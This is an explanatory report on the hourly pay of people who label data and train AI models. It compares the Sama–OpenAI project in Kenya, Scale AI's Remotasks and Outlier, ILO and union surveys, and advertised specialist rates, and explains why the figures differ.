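In surveys, typical pay is roughly $1 to $2 an hour in Kenya and India and $15 in the United States. A few workers on Scale AI's Remotasks platform have reported earning cents an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for American lawyers, but a lawyer may never get any hours at that rate, so it is not comparable with what workers have been paid.

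### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented case is in Kenya. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed payslips, contracts and other internal documents, and interviewed four Sama employees. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text snippets, many describing violence or sexual abuse. Sama's staff labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material, and OpenAI later built the filter into ChatGPT.

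Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior labellers. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, according to three employees. They also received a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets. After tax, agents took home at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2. The bonus made up almost 30% of an agent's pay before commission, so Sama's ordinary labelling work probably paid less.

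Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The shortfall is probably a little smaller than it looks, because legal minimums normally apply to pay before tax and the $1.32 is pay after tax.

Sama disputed the account. A spokesperson told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The bottom of the range is below the receptionist's minimum. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while the company said it expected 70.

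The contract rate was $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and pay for quality analysts and team leaders.

The project was small, with around three dozen workers and three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy at most 16,000 hours of work. Sama pulled out eight months early, and OpenAI put the final value at about $150,000, which would pay for 12,000 hours at the same rate, or roughly 330 for each of 36 people.

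The companies fell out over a separate pilot in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama said it ended the pilot when OpenAI sent instructions that covered illegal categories. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication and that it had never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse. Four employees told Perrigo that managers had blamed the split on an investigation Time magazine had just published into Sama's content moderation for Facebook, a job that paid as little as $1.50 an hour. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

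### Remotasks and Outlier

Remotasks pays by the task, so hourly earnings depend on how fast people work and whether the platform accepts the result. The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former freelancers for Scale AI for an investigation published in August 2023. According to CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), the Post found that workers in the Philippines often earned less than the minimum wage and that payments routinely arrived late or not at all. NextShark's *Multi-billion-dollar SF start-up Scale AI accused of exploiting Filipino workers* repeats the case of a 23-year-old who told the Post she had made 30 cents for four hours of work, or less than 8 cents an hour. Scale claimed to pay a living wage.

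Other reporters have found similar pay. Liljas, in *How AI development fostered a digital ‘sweatshop’*, describes a man in Cagayan de Oro who earned around 50 cents for about an hour spent drawing coloured lines along the lanes in 179 pictures of roads. AFP, in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), reports even lower pay of about one cent for a Remotasks task that can take several hours.

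The lowest of these amounts may come from unusually bad tasks, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Liljas's account of the road pictures is better evidence of everyday pay, because it describes an ordinary batch rather than a dispute. Scale says its rates at least match local minimum wages, and told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear.

Outlier, Scale's platform for training chatbots, advertises much higher rates, but many of the complaints are about unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. John, a worker in Brighton, started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective pay to $11.25 an hour.

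Three other Outlier workers estimated their effective pay at about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany, all below the national minimum wage. Each figure is one person's estimate and can't be checked as John's can, because the hours worked aren't given. Several workers said that the pay rate falls when a task takes longer than Outlier allows, and that on some projects a worker who hasn't finished by the end of the overtime gets nothing. One man in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had earned roughly $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended his account for an alleged breach of policy, and that he never received the money.

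Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in California in December 2024. His complaint alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay, according to *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (New England Biz Law Update, 2025). The US Department of Labor was investigating Scale's pay practices at the time, but *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (Babu, 2025) reports that it ended the investigation in May 2025.

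Scale later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the McKinney case. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar disputes, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. McKinney also alleged that Scale docked pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, moved people to lower-paid projects without notice, and took screenshots of their computers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers related accusations of spying. Scale denied liability and settled before trial, so the case did not establish how much it had underpaid anyone.

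### Surveys and earnings logs

Median earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk were about $2 an hour in a 2018 analysis by Kotaro Hara and colleagues, which covered 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers. Only 4% of the workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The analysis used records from a browser plug-in, which can measure unpaid time more accurately than workers can remember it. It included time spent searching for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. The data are old and cover only workers who chose to install the plug-in.

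For poorer countries, the most useful figures come from the ILO. Rani and colleagues report that people doing AI tasks on microtask platforms in developing countries earned an average of $2.10 an hour in a 2017 survey, with a median of $1.20. Surveys in India and Kenya in 2022 covered outsourcers as well as platforms:

| Workers, 2022 | Mean per hour | Median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| India, platforms | $3.70 | $1.70 |
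| India, outsourcers | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Kenya, platforms | $1.10 | $0.80 |
| Kenya, outsourcers | $1.10 | $1.10 |

In both countries, the median worker earned more at an outsourcer than on a platform, but mean pay at outsourcers was about the same or lower. In India, a small number of high earners pulled up the mean for platforms. Rani and colleagues had expected outsourcers to pay more than platforms, where workers compete with people all over the world, so the means surprised them.

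Judging by the Kenyan figures, OpenAI's project with Sama, including its bonus for explicit material, seems to have paid somewhat more than was usual for such work there that year. The comparison is rough, since Rani and colleagues do not specify whether their figures are before or after tax, or whether the hours include unpaid time.

Unpaid time can greatly reduce workers' effective hourly pay. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid.

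For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median working week had 29 paid hours. The union multiplies these to get $22,620 a year, which assumes that people work all 52 weeks. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

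The $15 also leaves out much of the time workers spend waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% received pay when there were no tasks. A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours would lower the effective rate to $13.59, and eight to $11.76.

How researchers find respondents can bias all these surveys. A union can most easily reach its members and people with complaints, who may have worse jobs than average. A survey that recruits through a platform can have the opposite problem, because it misses people who left after earning very little or who lost their accounts. With only 160 respondents, the American survey's results could also depend heavily on a few employers.

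### Why advertised rates are so much higher

*The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily summary of advertised pay from the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among those open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports higher offers for some professionals, with up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

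Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. For jobs in law, medicine and finance advertised to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For English-language work anywhere in the world, the platforms' advertised medians ranged from $12 to $160 an hour.

These rates are a poor guide to typical earnings, partly because they come from job advertisements, not hours of work. One post for a lawyer at $300 has the same weight as one that recruits a thousand general raters at $15. Specialist jobs may also stay open longer because few people qualify for them. AITraining.jobs takes its data from the public job boards of AI training platforms, so it probably misses most of the workers outsourcers hire locally in cities such as Nairobi.

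Platforms also post the same job many times. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) tracked more than 5,770 advertisements between March and July 2025 from Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors". The advertisements had only 238 different titles. Mindrift said it posts roles in many regions because freelancers anywhere can apply.

Being accepted by Mindrift does not guarantee work. The company pays for each task that a worker completes accurately, and workers told Pulitzer Center that they had waited weeks or months for tasks. A Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on tests and another month waiting for her first task. Mindrift later blocked her account, which still had about $140 in it. The company said that contributors typically work "only a few hours per week". Four hours a week at $60 would bring in $240, less than the $435 that an American rater makes from 29 hours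 at $15.

Mercor spends roughly $130 a day per contractor, based on the New York Times's figures, which also suggests that its contractors either work short hours or earn much less than $90 an hour. At $90 an hour, that spending would cover less than an hour and a half of work per contractor each day, and even less if Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors.

There is less evidence on whether pay is falling. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association told Pulitzer Center that pay gets worse as more people enter the field, even for the most skilled. Mercor paid a lower rate on the project that replaced Musen, but this is weak evidence of a general decline because the company's average spending per contractor appears to have risen since then.

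### Comparing countries

The figures below measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Country and year | Workers | Amount per hour | Type of pay rate | Local minimum wage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2021–22 | Sama staff on OpenAI's project | $1.32 to $2 | Take-home pay | $1.52 (Nairobi receptionist) | Perrigo |
| Kenya, 2022 | Outsourcers' workers | $1.10 | Median earnings in a survey | Not given | Rani and colleagues |
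| India, 2022 | Outsourcers' workers | $2.00 | Median earnings in a survey | Not given | Rani and colleagues |
| Philippines, undated | One Remotasks worker | about $0.50 | Piecework earnings for one batch | Not given | Liljas |
| Britain, 2024–25 | One Outlier worker | $11.25 | Effective hourly pay | Just under $15 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Portugal, 2025 | One Outlier worker | about $4 | Effective hourly pay, own estimate | More than $4 | AlgorithmWatch |
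| United States, 2025 | 160 data workers | $15 | Median wage in a survey | $7.25 (federal) | Communications Workers of America |
| United States, 2026 | Mathematics and science roles | $90 | Median advertised rate | $7.25 (federal) | AITraining.jobs |

The table has no row for Latin America because the available figure is a price per task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Five-cent tasks pay $3 an hour if each takes one minute, but 30 cents an hour if each takes ten.

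Communications Workers of America argues that American data workers face conditions similar to those in the Global South. The survey supports this claim on insecurity and unpaid waiting time, but the American median wage is almost 14 times what workers for outsourcing companies earned in Kenya. Kenyan prices would have to be about a fourteenth of American prices to cancel out that difference.

Some of the gap is deliberate. Mindrift bases its rates partly on the cost of living in each region. These differences give people in low-paid countries a reason to work through someone else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In such arrangements the account's owner and the worker split the pay, so the platform's records would show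 an American earning the full rate when someone in another country had done the work for only part of it.
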